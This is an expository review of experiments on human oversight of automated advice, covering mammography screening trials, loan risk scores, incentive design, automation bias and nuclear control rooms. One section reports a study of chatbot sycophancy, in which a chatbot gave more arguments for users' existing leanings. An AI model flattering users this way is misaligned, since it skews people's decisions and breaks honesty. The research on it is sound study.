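Computer-aided detection can be used to test whether laboratory findings transfer to the clinic when the work does involve a machine. The software marks spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each mark deserves attention. US regulators approved it in 1998. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that radiologists used it for under 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. The public insurer Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 its use had reached 74% among Medicare patients.

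The early laboratory studies that favoured the software measured how many cancers it marked on selected mammograms. They tested only the software, so they couldn't show what a radiologist would do with the marks.

Reader studies came closer to the real task. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that earlier readers had passed as clear. In 31 of these cases, doctors later diagnosed an interval cancer, meaning one found before the next screening round. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42% of the cancers, up from 32%, but their false alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 24%.

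In signal detection terms, d′ hardly changed (0.49 without the software and 0.51 with it), while the criterion fell from 0.71 to 0.45. The software made the radiologists more willing to recall women but no better at telling which ones had cancer, which is unsurprising, since it also marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases. Without the software, they could have caught about as many cancers by lowering their threshold for recall.

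The gains in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* were smaller. Specialists' hit rate rose from 81.1% to 84.3% and trainees' from 75.4% to 78.0%, or about one extra cancer per reader in a set containing 30. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which the software made no difference.

Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 mammograms that 271 American radiologists had read in ordinary practice between 2003 and 2009.

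| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Healthy women cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers caught by the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The software did not improve accuracy on any of these measures, even when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with it. The last row suggests the software may have done harm, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because that result comes from a subgroup. Nobody assigned mammograms to the software at random, and clinics may have used it more on difficult cases.

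An earlier analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarized in NEJM Clinician, followed clinics as they adopted the software. Recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% of mammograms, and the share of cancers caught did not change. False alarms therefore increased in both the laboratory and the clinics, though much less in the clinics, and cancers caught increased only in the laboratory.

A calculation by Lehman and colleagues helps explain this. On the most optimistic estimate, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer among 1,000 women, but it would also place between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss nearly all the others to keep recalls within accepted limits.

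In the reader study, by contrast, about a quarter of the 19 radiologists' cases had cancer, and a needless recall inconvenienced nobody. If the software helps mainly by leading radiologists to recall more women, a clinic that limits recalls will lose most of the benefit. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

The studies of routine use measured how well the radiologist and the software performed together, not how well the radiologist oversaw the software. Radiologists must have rejected the great majority of false marks, since they recalled only about nine women in 100. But the totals don't show how often they dismissed a correct mark, or judged an image normal because it had no mark.

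### AI support in randomised screening

Researchers have tested newer AI systems more strictly. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

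Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The cancer counts come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
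| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI procedure narrowly passed, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

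The rise in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant, but about two thirds of it doesn't depend on preventing any interval cancers. The share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Had there been 93 interval cancers in both groups, the share with AI would still have been 78.4%. The extra cancers may be ones that would otherwise have surfaced later, or ones that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first interpretation, because most of them were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. It also reports that the AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

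These results look much better than reader studies of wrong AI advice, such as Taib and colleagues' experiment, would suggest, but both findings can be true. Suppose an AI flags 85 of 100 cancers and misses the other 15. If readers' hit rate on those 15 falls from 71% to 39%, as it did for Taib and colleagues' median reader, they miss about five more cancers. They make up for this if their hit rate on the 85 flagged cancers rises by six percentage points.

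MASAI measured the whole pathway: the AI's scores, the decision about how many radiologists should read each image, and the radiologists' use of the marks. Gommers and colleagues don't report a separate hit rate for the AI's errors, so the trial can't confirm or refute Taib and colleagues' finding. A health service needs results for the whole pathway to decide whether to adopt the procedure, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether the radiologist is an effective safeguard against the AI.

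A trial like this could also measure oversight. Researchers would run the AI on the control group's images without showing anyone the output, then compare how often radiologists in each group caught the cancers that the AI had scored low. They would have to count only one of the two radiologists who read each control image, because only one radiologist reads each low-scoring image in the AI group.

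A trial the size of MASAI would have just enough cases. In Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI scored about 13% of cancers found at screening and 55% of interval cancers below 10. If those shares held in Sweden, each group would contain between 85 and 90 cancers with scores below 10. That is enough to detect a fall in the hit rate from 40% to 20%, but not a much smaller one.

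*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as an independent third reader and the two radiologists did not see its results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI's output therefore could not make the two radiologists less careful, and any oversight of it took place at the conference. Reading by all three worked better than ordinary double reading, but this is again a result for the whole pathway.

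Results from routine screening in other countries are consistent with MASAI's. The German and Danish figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | With AI | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | 5.0 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Germany (PRAIM) | 5.7 | 6.7 | No |
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 | No |

The German and Danish comparisons did not assign women at random, so some of the difference may come from who was screened or from other changes. They also measured the pathway as a whole, so they can't show whether radiologists caught the AI's errors. But the increases are similar in size, which makes it less likely that the Swedish result was specific to one place. That was a reasonable concern. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that MASAI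 used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were mostly experienced.

A trial in England is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its stated aim, to find out whether AI tools improve early detection, also concerns the pathway. With more than six times as many women as MASAI, the trial should include enough cancers missed by the AI to measure oversight fairly precisely, if the researchers record what the AI showed and what each radiologist decided.

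## Loans, forecasts and trading: experiments on financial decisions

A lender that refuses an applicant usually doesn't learn whether she would have repaid, whereas a screening programme learns about many of the cancers it missed because they show up later. This missing information affects the design of lending experiments, which are otherwise fairly easy to build because so much of the real work consists of reading a file on a screen.

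Researchers start with old loans, so they know who repaid. They train an algorithm on some of the loans to predict default, then use it to give the others a risk score. Participants read a short profile of each borrower, with or without the score, and either decide whether to approve the loan or estimate its risk. Researchers often pay participants according to how well their answers match what happened.

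### Estimating the risk on 300 old loans

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran an online experiment in March 2019. They used 206,913 loans that the American company Lending Club had issued in 2015 and that borrowers had since repaid or defaulted on. Their algorithm used seven facts, including the applicant's income and credit score and the loan's size and interest rate. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it assigned the defaulter the higher risk about 71% of the time. For the experiment they drew 300 loans, of which 26% had ended in default.

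Each of 732 members of the public saw 40 of these loans and estimated the chance of default in steps of ten percentage points. They did not approve or decline anything. They earned $2 plus up to 5 cents per loan, in proportion to a measure called the Brier score:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The score is 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 20% scores 0.96 if the borrower repaid and 0.36 if the borrower defaulted. Researchers like this formula because people earn the most, on average, by reporting the risk they believe is correct.

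| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.757 |
| Profile and algorithm's score | 0.802 |
| Profile first, then the algorithm's score after their own estimate | 0.813 |
| Profile and algorithm's score, then the true outcome | 0.779 |
| (Algorithm alone) | 0.823 |

The algorithm's score made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. Someone who answered 30% for every loan, without reading the files, would average about 0.806, slightly more than people who simply saw the algorithm's score.

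People who made their own estimate first did best, partly because they learned from the algorithm. Even their first estimates, made before they saw the score for that loan, averaged 0.799. They improved in general accuracy rather than in resistance to errors. Pesapane and colleagues found little sign that rating a mammogram first better protected radiologists against wrong advice.

Showing people the algorithm's score and then telling them each loan's true outcome made them less accurate than showing them the score alone. A loan is either repaid or not, and many participants seem to have started treating their estimates as yes-or-no answers. They chose 0% almost three times as often on later loans as on the first.

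### When a risk score is wrong

Green and Chen also tested whether people relied on the algorithm more when its estimates were closer to the truth. Only one of the five groups that saw the loan scores did, and that group also saw explanations. In a parallel experiment about criminal defendants, the group with explanations relied on the algorithm less when its estimates were closer to the truth.

I would not blame the participants much for this. One in five borrowers with an accurate score of 20% will default, so a default doesn't show that the score was wrong. Someone who reads the same seven facts as the algorithm cannot tell which borrowers those will be. A better test of oversight would contain errors that a careful reader could find, such as an income with an extra zero or a payslip that contradicts the application.

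The same problem affects an experiment that Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova summarize in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. Its task was not financial. At ETH, a technical university in Switzerland, 292 students read short personal profiles and predicted how well each person had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person. The researchers had chosen human estimates that almost matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

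Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Oversight therefore increased the model's uptake relative to an equally accurate person, which is different from making people prefer the model to their own judgement.

The students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the students failed to act as an emergency brake. But a model's largest errors often concern people whose results didn't fit their profiles, such as a strong student who had a bad day, and the profile was all the students had. The experiment is good evidence that oversight adds little when the overseer has no information beyond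 what the model uses, but weaker evidence about overseers who can get more, such as a loan officer who can phone the applicant's employer.

### Loans that nobody granted

Green and Chen used only loans that the lender had granted, so they knew the outcome of every loan. This restriction limits which errors an experiment can include.

Suppose an algorithm recommends approving 600 of 1,000 loan applicants and refusing 400, and the lender follows it. A researcher later gives all 1,000 files to a loan officer. She would refuse 50 of the 600 approved applicants, and the researcher can check how many of those 50 defaulted. She would also approve 50 of the 400 refused applicants, but the researcher can't tell how many of them would have repaid, because nobody lent them money. An experiment with past loans can therefore measure how well overseers catch bad approvals, but not how well they catch wrongful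 refusals, which are the errors that applicants most need overseers to catch.

The missing outcomes can also make a sensible participant look wrong. Suppose 40% of low-income applicants would default. A bank officer who can read their account statements approves the better half, and 20% of those default. A participant who sees only the income and estimates 40% is right about low-income applicants as a whole. She still scores poorly because the experiment includes only the applicants the officer approved.

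A loan file can also reflect the lender's judgement. Lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more, so even participants without the algorithm could probably infer something about the risk from the interest rate in Green and Chen's profiles.

A lender could learn whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a small random sample of them, but some will default, and the lender will bear the loss. Credit records from other lenders are cheaper, although refused applicants who get a loan elsewhere may be better risks than those who don't.

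### Professionals and invented borrowers

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They created their own applicants for the study.

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did two tasks. For the hiring experiment, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending experiment, they played a trust game in which each received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, that an investment turned into 300. They could then return any amount from 0 to 300 units to the lender. Because everybody did both tasks, the researchers had an outcome for every applicant, including those an algorithm would have turned down.

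The researchers then trained two kinds of algorithm to recommend applicants: a "generic" one that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and a "fair" one that used neither. That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided without advice, a third had advice from the generic algorithm and a third from the fair one. The researchers told the group advised by the generic algorithm that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

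The professionals were as likely to follow the generic algorithm as the fair one. The generic advice biased their choices against women and Italians. The fair algorithm reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and the professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country. In interviews for the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), participants generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

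In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret by itself. With two applicants to choose from, someone tossing a coin would agree with the algorithm about half the time, and someone who shared its preferences would agree more often without being influenced by it. The comparison with professionals who had no advice is much more informative.

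Judging by their earnings, the banking professionals seem to have done no better than if they had picked applicants at random. They received whatever one of their chosen applicants had returned in the trust game, which averaged €4.40. The average applicant returned 108 units, or about €4.60. However, the pairs the professionals saw may not have been typical of all 528.

This is understandable, because everyone in the trust game had enough money to repay, and repayment depended only on whether they wanted to. A banker's knowledge of debts, job losses and business plans is little help in predicting that. The algorithms appeared to do much better, with 85% to 92% of their classifications correct. But Gaudeul and colleagues did not test them on a separate set of applicants, and acknowledge that this may exaggerate how well the algorithms generalize. The experiment provides fairly good evidence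 that a warning about discrimination does not make professionals reject biased advice. It provides little evidence of how well they judge credit, because the lending task was a proxy, even though the participants were real bankers.

### Better estimates without better decisions

In their 2019 experiment, Green and Chen asked participants only to estimate risk, but overseers also have to make decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) therefore tested whether better estimates lead to better decisions. In its lending experiment, 1,100 online participants considered applications for government home-improvement loans. These loans are meant to help people on low incomes, so participants had to weigh the risk of default against the benefit of lending. About three quarters approved or rejected 30 applications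 each, and the rest estimated the risk for 40 each. Half of each group saw an algorithm's risk score.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Accuracy of the estimates (Brier score) | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Decisions that matched the outcome | 72.2% | 70.5% |

People who saw the score thought the applicants were much less risky, and their estimates were more accurate. Yet people deciding on applications rejected about as many with the score as without it, although the lower estimates should have led to fewer rejections. Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more cautious about any given level of risk. By their calculation, an applicant whose risk people put at 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and 18.8% with it. When they simulated a score that changed only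 the estimates, the rejection rate fell to 14.9%.

Another possible explanation is that the estimates and the decisions came from different people with different incentives. Those who estimated risk could earn up to $1 extra for accuracy, while those who approved or rejected applications got a flat $3. If the deciders largely ignored the score, their rejection rate would hardly change, and this would appear in the analysis as greater caution.

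They can't have ignored it completely, because changes in the rejection rate for individual applicants followed changes in the estimated risk to some extent. Green and Chen also had a good reason for using separate groups: asking people to estimate the risk first would have made them think about risk even without a score. But the difference in pay makes it harder to know how much of the apparent caution is real.

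### What participants earn for a right answer

Payment has to replace the consequences that an overseer faces at work. With flat pay, a careful participant earns no more than one who accepts every recommendation, so the researcher depends on participants' interest in the task or sense of duty. Paying for accuracy gives participants a reason to try, though sometimes a small one. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, the difference between the average score without the algorithm and the algorithm's score was worth about 13 cents over all 40 loans.

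Payment also determines which decisions are best. Suppose one group of participants gets accuracy pay, earning 10 cents for every decision that matches the outcome. Another group gets lender's pay. They earn 10 cents for each approved loan that the borrower repays, lose 40 cents for each one that defaults, and get nothing for a declined loan. The table shows average earnings per file, in cents.

| Risk of default | Accuracy pay: approve | Accuracy pay: decline | Lender's pay: approve | Lender's pay: decline |
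|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | 7 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | −20 | 0 |

With accuracy pay, it is best to approve any loan with a risk below 50%. With lender's pay, the limit is 20%, since approving pays off only when:

risk of default < gain from a repaid loan / (gain from a repaid loan + loss from a default)

If an algorithm recommends approving a loan with a 30% risk of default, a participant paid for accuracy should accept the recommendation, while one paid according to the lender's profits and losses should overrule it, even if both estimate the same risk. A real lender usually loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan, so paying for accuracy probably makes participants more lenient than loan officers.

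A bonus for reaching a threshold can discourage oversight. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) mentions a study that paid a $5 bonus to anyone who was more than 65% accurate. If the AI in such a study were right 80% of the time, the safest way to earn the bonus would be to accept all its advice.

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by online crowd workers. Researchers paid workers a base amount in 83 of these studies and also offered a bonus in 47 of those. The other 36 offered base pay alone, although Kaur and colleagues also report this number as 41. Most researchers did not explain how they set the amounts. A few added penalties, for example deducting 2 cents for a wrong prediction and paying 5 cents for a right one.

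Many researchers said they used bonuses to make the experiment more like real life, but only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how pay may have affected the results. The few experiments that varied the pay had conflicting results. In one, rewards changed how much people over-relied on the AI, while in another, higher stakes did not change how much people trusted a model. The experiments used different tasks and measured different things, so the conflict may have little to do with the payments.

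In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, banking professionals earned more by choosing applicants who returned more money, and nothing for treating applicants fairly. If gender or nationality helped to predict repayment at all, correcting the generic algorithm's bias would have cost them money. These incentives may be quite realistic, given what participants said about their employers' interests. But a bank that rewarded its staff for fair decisions might get a different result.

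### Thirty tasks chosen by somebody else

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Researchers who design their own tasks may unintentionally design ones in which their hypothesis holds, so Conlon and Schwardmann adopted 30 tasks from an earlier study by Enke and colleagues.

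The tasks cover much of economics. In one, participants divide money between a savings account and a real stock-market fund, and receive whatever their investment is worth a year later. In another, they forecast a made-up company's earnings and get a bonus if they come within $3,000 of the correct figure. They also forecast the return on the American stock market, with no payment for accuracy.

Each of the 1,510 participants did ten of the tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, then in most cases talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before making their final decision. The standard chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% expected the opposite.

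The chatbot moved people significantly closer together in ten tasks and significantly further apart in one. A researcher who had happened to study only that one task could have published the opposite conclusion, which is the error the adopted set protects against. At the 10% significance level that Conlon and Schwardmann used here, one or two of the 30 tasks would be expected to show a significant move apart by chance alone.

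Using an existing set of tasks doesn't remove every influence of a study's design. Participants earned a bonus if their conversations ranked in the more engaged half, which may have made them take the chatbot more seriously than they would at home. The tasks also involve advice on a person's own choices, so they don't measure oversight. Researchers could build a similar set for oversight, with loan files, exam answers and medical images that contain errors chosen by people with no stake in the hypothesis.

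### Lenders whose staff can overrule a model

A lender can study oversight in practice by letting some of its staff, chosen at random, adjust a credit model's output. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a field experiment on this kind of discretion in AI-based lending. *The Power of Disagreement*, a later field experiment, examines how people and algorithms evaluate loans together. In another, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to study whether customers benefit from a human adviser's involvement in AI-based investment advice.

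Field experiments like these involve real customers and real money. But researchers who compare only loan or investment outcomes with and without human involvement measure the effect of the whole pathway, as the MASAI trial did for breast screening. A loan portfolio could improve because staff caught the model's errors or because they became stricter with everyone.

Overrides also change which outcomes the lender can observe. If a loan officer overrules the model's refusal, the lender learns whether the applicant repays, but if the officer overrules an approval, there is no loan and so no repayment to observe. A lender could observe outcomes for both kinds of override by recording every override and carrying out only a random half of them. Suppose officers want to refuse 200 applicants whom the model approved, and the lender gives 100 of them a loan anyway. If 25 of those default, compared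 with 8 in 100 of the other approved applicants, then the officers are spotting risks that the model misses.

Green and Chen's evidence on how people overrule risk scores at work comes mostly from courts. American judges who see a score before deciding whether to detain a defendant often override recommendations to release, and Green and Chen report that this has kept detention rates much higher than reformers expected. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges also relied on the scores less over time. In Green and Chen's own experiment with invented court decisions, the score lowered the detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%, but the sessions lasted about 19 minutes, too short to test whether the effect would fade over months.

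Green and Chen defend experiments with lay participants partly because behaviour in earlier experiments closely matched that of judges. This supports using such experiments to find possible problems before a court or lender adopts a score, but it doesn't show that the experiments can predict how often a loan officer will overrule the score.

### Overseeing a trading system

None of the experiments described here simulates a trading desk or a working credit desk. Participants judge separate files or make single choices, whereas someone overseeing a trading algorithm watches it buy and sell continuously and must decide when to stop it. That job is closer to supervising a reactor than to reading loan applications, so a microworld would suit studies of it better than a set of cases.

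The researcher would have to choose between replaying recorded prices and simulating traders. Replaying prices would give every participant the same events, but recorded prices don't respond to the algorithm's orders, while in a real market a large sale can push the price down. Simulated traders would respond, but the market would then differ slightly between participants after their first interventions.

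If a participant stopped the algorithm in a simulator, the researcher could run the same market again with the algorithm left on, which old loan files and field trials don't allow. She could then tell whether the stop was justified, which a bank can rarely do.

Payment would be harder to get right. Traders can lose their bonuses and their jobs, but researchers can't normally take money from participants. Once a participant has lost her whole bonus, further losses cost her nothing, so she might as well let the algorithm keep trading in the hope that it wins the money back.

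## When a laboratory finding can be carried over to practice

Most laboratory studies differ from practice, for example in what people stand to lose, which may be a bonus rather than a job. Only some of these differences affect whether a finding carries over. The surest way to find out which ones do is to compare the two settings directly, as researchers have done with simulators and roads, and with test sets and clinics. Such comparisons exist for only a few tasks. For other tasks, people who want to use a laboratory result have to rely on an argument that it carries over.

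Suppose a bank reads that a new display raised overseers' hit rate by 15 percentage points in an experiment. To expect the same benefit for its own loan officers, the bank has to accept four premises:

1. The same process produces the behaviour in the laboratory and at the bank.
2. The participants resemble the loan officers in the respects that matter.
3. The features that change the size of the effect, such as the failure rate and the time per file, are alike in both places.
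4. The outcome that the researchers measured is the one the bank cares about.

If all four premises are true, the result should have absolute validity. Relative validity is enough for choosing between two displays, and it can hold even if the third premise fails in some ways.

### Whether the same process is at work

A low hit rate can come from poor sensitivity or a high criterion, so students and operators can miss the same share of errors for different reasons. A matching hit rate therefore doesn't show that the process is the same in both groups.

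Researchers have argued most directly about whether laboratory findings carry over to practice in studies of the degree of automation (DOA), or how much of a job the machine does. A system that only highlights a reading has a low degree, and one that chooses an action and carries it out has a high degree. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the claim that more automation improves routine work and lightens the workload, but leaves people performing worse when it fails because they have lost track of the situation. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which they concede lacked real operators in complex settings.

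In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews followed procedures using a computerised system, which ran in a manual mode and at three higher degrees of automation. During the scenario, a pressure relief valve failed to close. The table compares the lumberjack predictions with the results.

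| As automation increases | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Improves | Not measured |
| Performance after a failure | Gets worse | No significant effect |
| Workload | Falls | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Falls | Rose |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the model to complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the model, and gave five reasons.

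Their most important objection is that the automation never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the procedure system neither stopped working unexpectedly nor recommended a wrong step. A system meant to help crews manage faults could well improve their performance as long as it keeps working.

They also object to how the researchers measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. The ratings may not show whether operators knew the state of the plant, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

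Without a measure of routine performance, the study could not test half of the supposed trade-off, and its small sample weakens the test of the other half. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two degrees of automation has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, which is a very large effect.

Finally, Wickens and colleagues object that the researchers discounted what the operators themselves reported. Those results are in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides that appears to describe the same experiment. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased (F = 5.12, p < 0.01), which Jamieson and Skraaning count as support for the lumberjack model. The evidence for better situation awareness was weaker (F = 2.68, p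 = 0.05). The slides list an effect size of 0.30 for the awareness result, but the formula that reproduces their other two effect sizes gives 0.11. The larger figure may describe a steady trend across the four conditions rather than the differences between them.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave the analysis 94% power, and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is a fair answer to the complaint about sample size, although the power figure assumes a particular effect size, and the analysis could still have missed a smaller effect. They have also argued that the operators' complaints could come from being unfamiliar with the new system.

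Their other evidence is mixed. The slides describe an earlier experiment on a simulator at the French utility EDF, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect after failures. Its statistics imply only about six participants, if each worked at every degree of automation. One slide describes the participants as mostly engineers, and another describes them as licensed operators. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that perceived workload in a complex control environment fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted phases. This agrees with the lumberjack prediction about workload and not with the nuclear result, but a disruption to the work is not necessarily a failure of the automation.

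For human oversight, the objection about the valve seems decisive. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that professionals lose track of a plant just because software does more of the procedure. It provides no evidence about whether they would notice a wrong recommendation, because the software never made one. A better test would have the system give one wrong instruction late in the session, with different crews at each degree of automation.

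There is a stronger case that other findings reflect a shared process, because the same pattern appears in very different tasks. In both the life-support microworld and Volvo's track experiments, some people had the evidence available and still left the decision to the machine.

### Pilots, students and crowd workers

Early research on automation bias tested both professionals and students. In the 1998 study *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios that invited two kinds of error, and the pilots made both. They made omission errors, overlooking problems because the automated aid did not flag them, and commission errors, following the aid's wrong advice although other instruments contradicted it.

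In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simpler flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had a computerised aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and students without it performed better. This comparison group makes it possible to attribute the extra errors to the aid.

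Together, the two studies make it unlikely that only beginners show automation bias. They don't show whether the bias is equally strong in students and pilots, because the tasks and aids differed. Testing that would require both groups to fly the same scenarios with and without the same aid.

Even when students and professionals make the same kind of error, the same remedy may not work for both. Two parallel studies tested students and professional pilots, both alone and in crews of two, and found that automation bias persisted in the crews. Training about the bias reduced omission errors among the students. The best predictors of the pilots' performance were how they did on a control leg of the flight and how important each event was. The pilots may have used their knowledge of which events are dangerous to decide what to check, and most students don't have that knowledge.

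Recruiting professionals doesn't guarantee that a study resembles practice. For example, one study used real bankers but had them predict behaviour in a trust game. Members of the public, however, are suitable participants for a study of people who own partly automated cars.

Many experiments on AI advice don't try to match participants to the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments on whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. They found that:

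- 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers.
- About 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.
- 7 used a simulated AI instead of a real one.
- 11 acknowledged the limits of using lay people or tasks that didn't fit them.

Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and kept only experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, so their count excludes research with looser measures. The experiments had 309 participants on average. A sample that large gives a precise estimate of how crowd workers behave, but adding more crowd workers would not make it a better estimate of how loan officers behave.

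Simulated AI adds the problem of invented errors, which may be much easier or harder to spot than those of a real system.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has sponsored a more careful way to use novices. Researchers ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. A formerly licensed operator on the research team helped make the experiments comparable. This approach lets researchers use cheap participants to narrow down the possibilities and save the scarce experts for the findings that matter. The check is necessary because students and operators can differ in how strongly they respond, as they did on Rancor when something failed.

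### Recalculating an average for a different workforce

If novices and experts respond differently to a display, the average effect a study measures depends on its mix of the two. Small studies often have too few participants to show whether the groups differ. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills asked 11 physicians and 10 medical students to assess children's forearm fractures with two versions of a scripted advice system. One version recommended a diagnosis and treatment, while the other gave feedback on the user's own ideas.

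When the advice was wrong, the choice of version seemed to affect students more than physicians, with a difference of 0.57 standard deviations between the groups. But a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Researchers would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their study was underpowered but still suggest that only novices over-relied on the second version. The note under their results table also gives the opposite direction from the one in their text.

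If researchers do have a good estimate for each group, they can correct for the mix of people by reweighting. They multiply each group's effect by that group's share in practice and add the results:

average effect = (share of novices × effect on novices) + (share of experts × effect on experts)

Suppose a new display has the following effects on the hit rate:

| | Old display | New display | Effect | Share in laboratory | Share at work |
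|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 70% | +20 points | 90% | 20% |
| Experts | 80% | 84% | +4 points | 10% | 80% |

The average effect in the laboratory is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4, or 18.4 points. At work it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4, or 7.2 points. The experiment measured both groups correctly, but its average effect is more than twice what the employer should expect. If the display distracted experts and lowered their hit rate by 6 points instead of raising it by 4, the laboratory average would still be a gain of 17.4 points, but the average at work would be a loss of 0.8 points.

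Each group's share should be the proportion of wrong outputs it handles, not its proportion of the staff. If experts make up half the staff but handle 80% of the files that contain errors, their share is 80%.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when the experiment included few people from the group given the most weight. Suppose the experiment had 200 participants, half with each display, and individual hit rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points. Only 10 experts used each display, but their results now determine most of the estimate. The 95% confidence interval around the 7.2 points would run from about −3 to 18, so the employer could not be confident that the display helps. If the researchers had recruited 100 novices and 100 experts instead, the interval would run from about 2 to 12. Researchers therefore benefit from finding out who does the job before they recruit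 participants.

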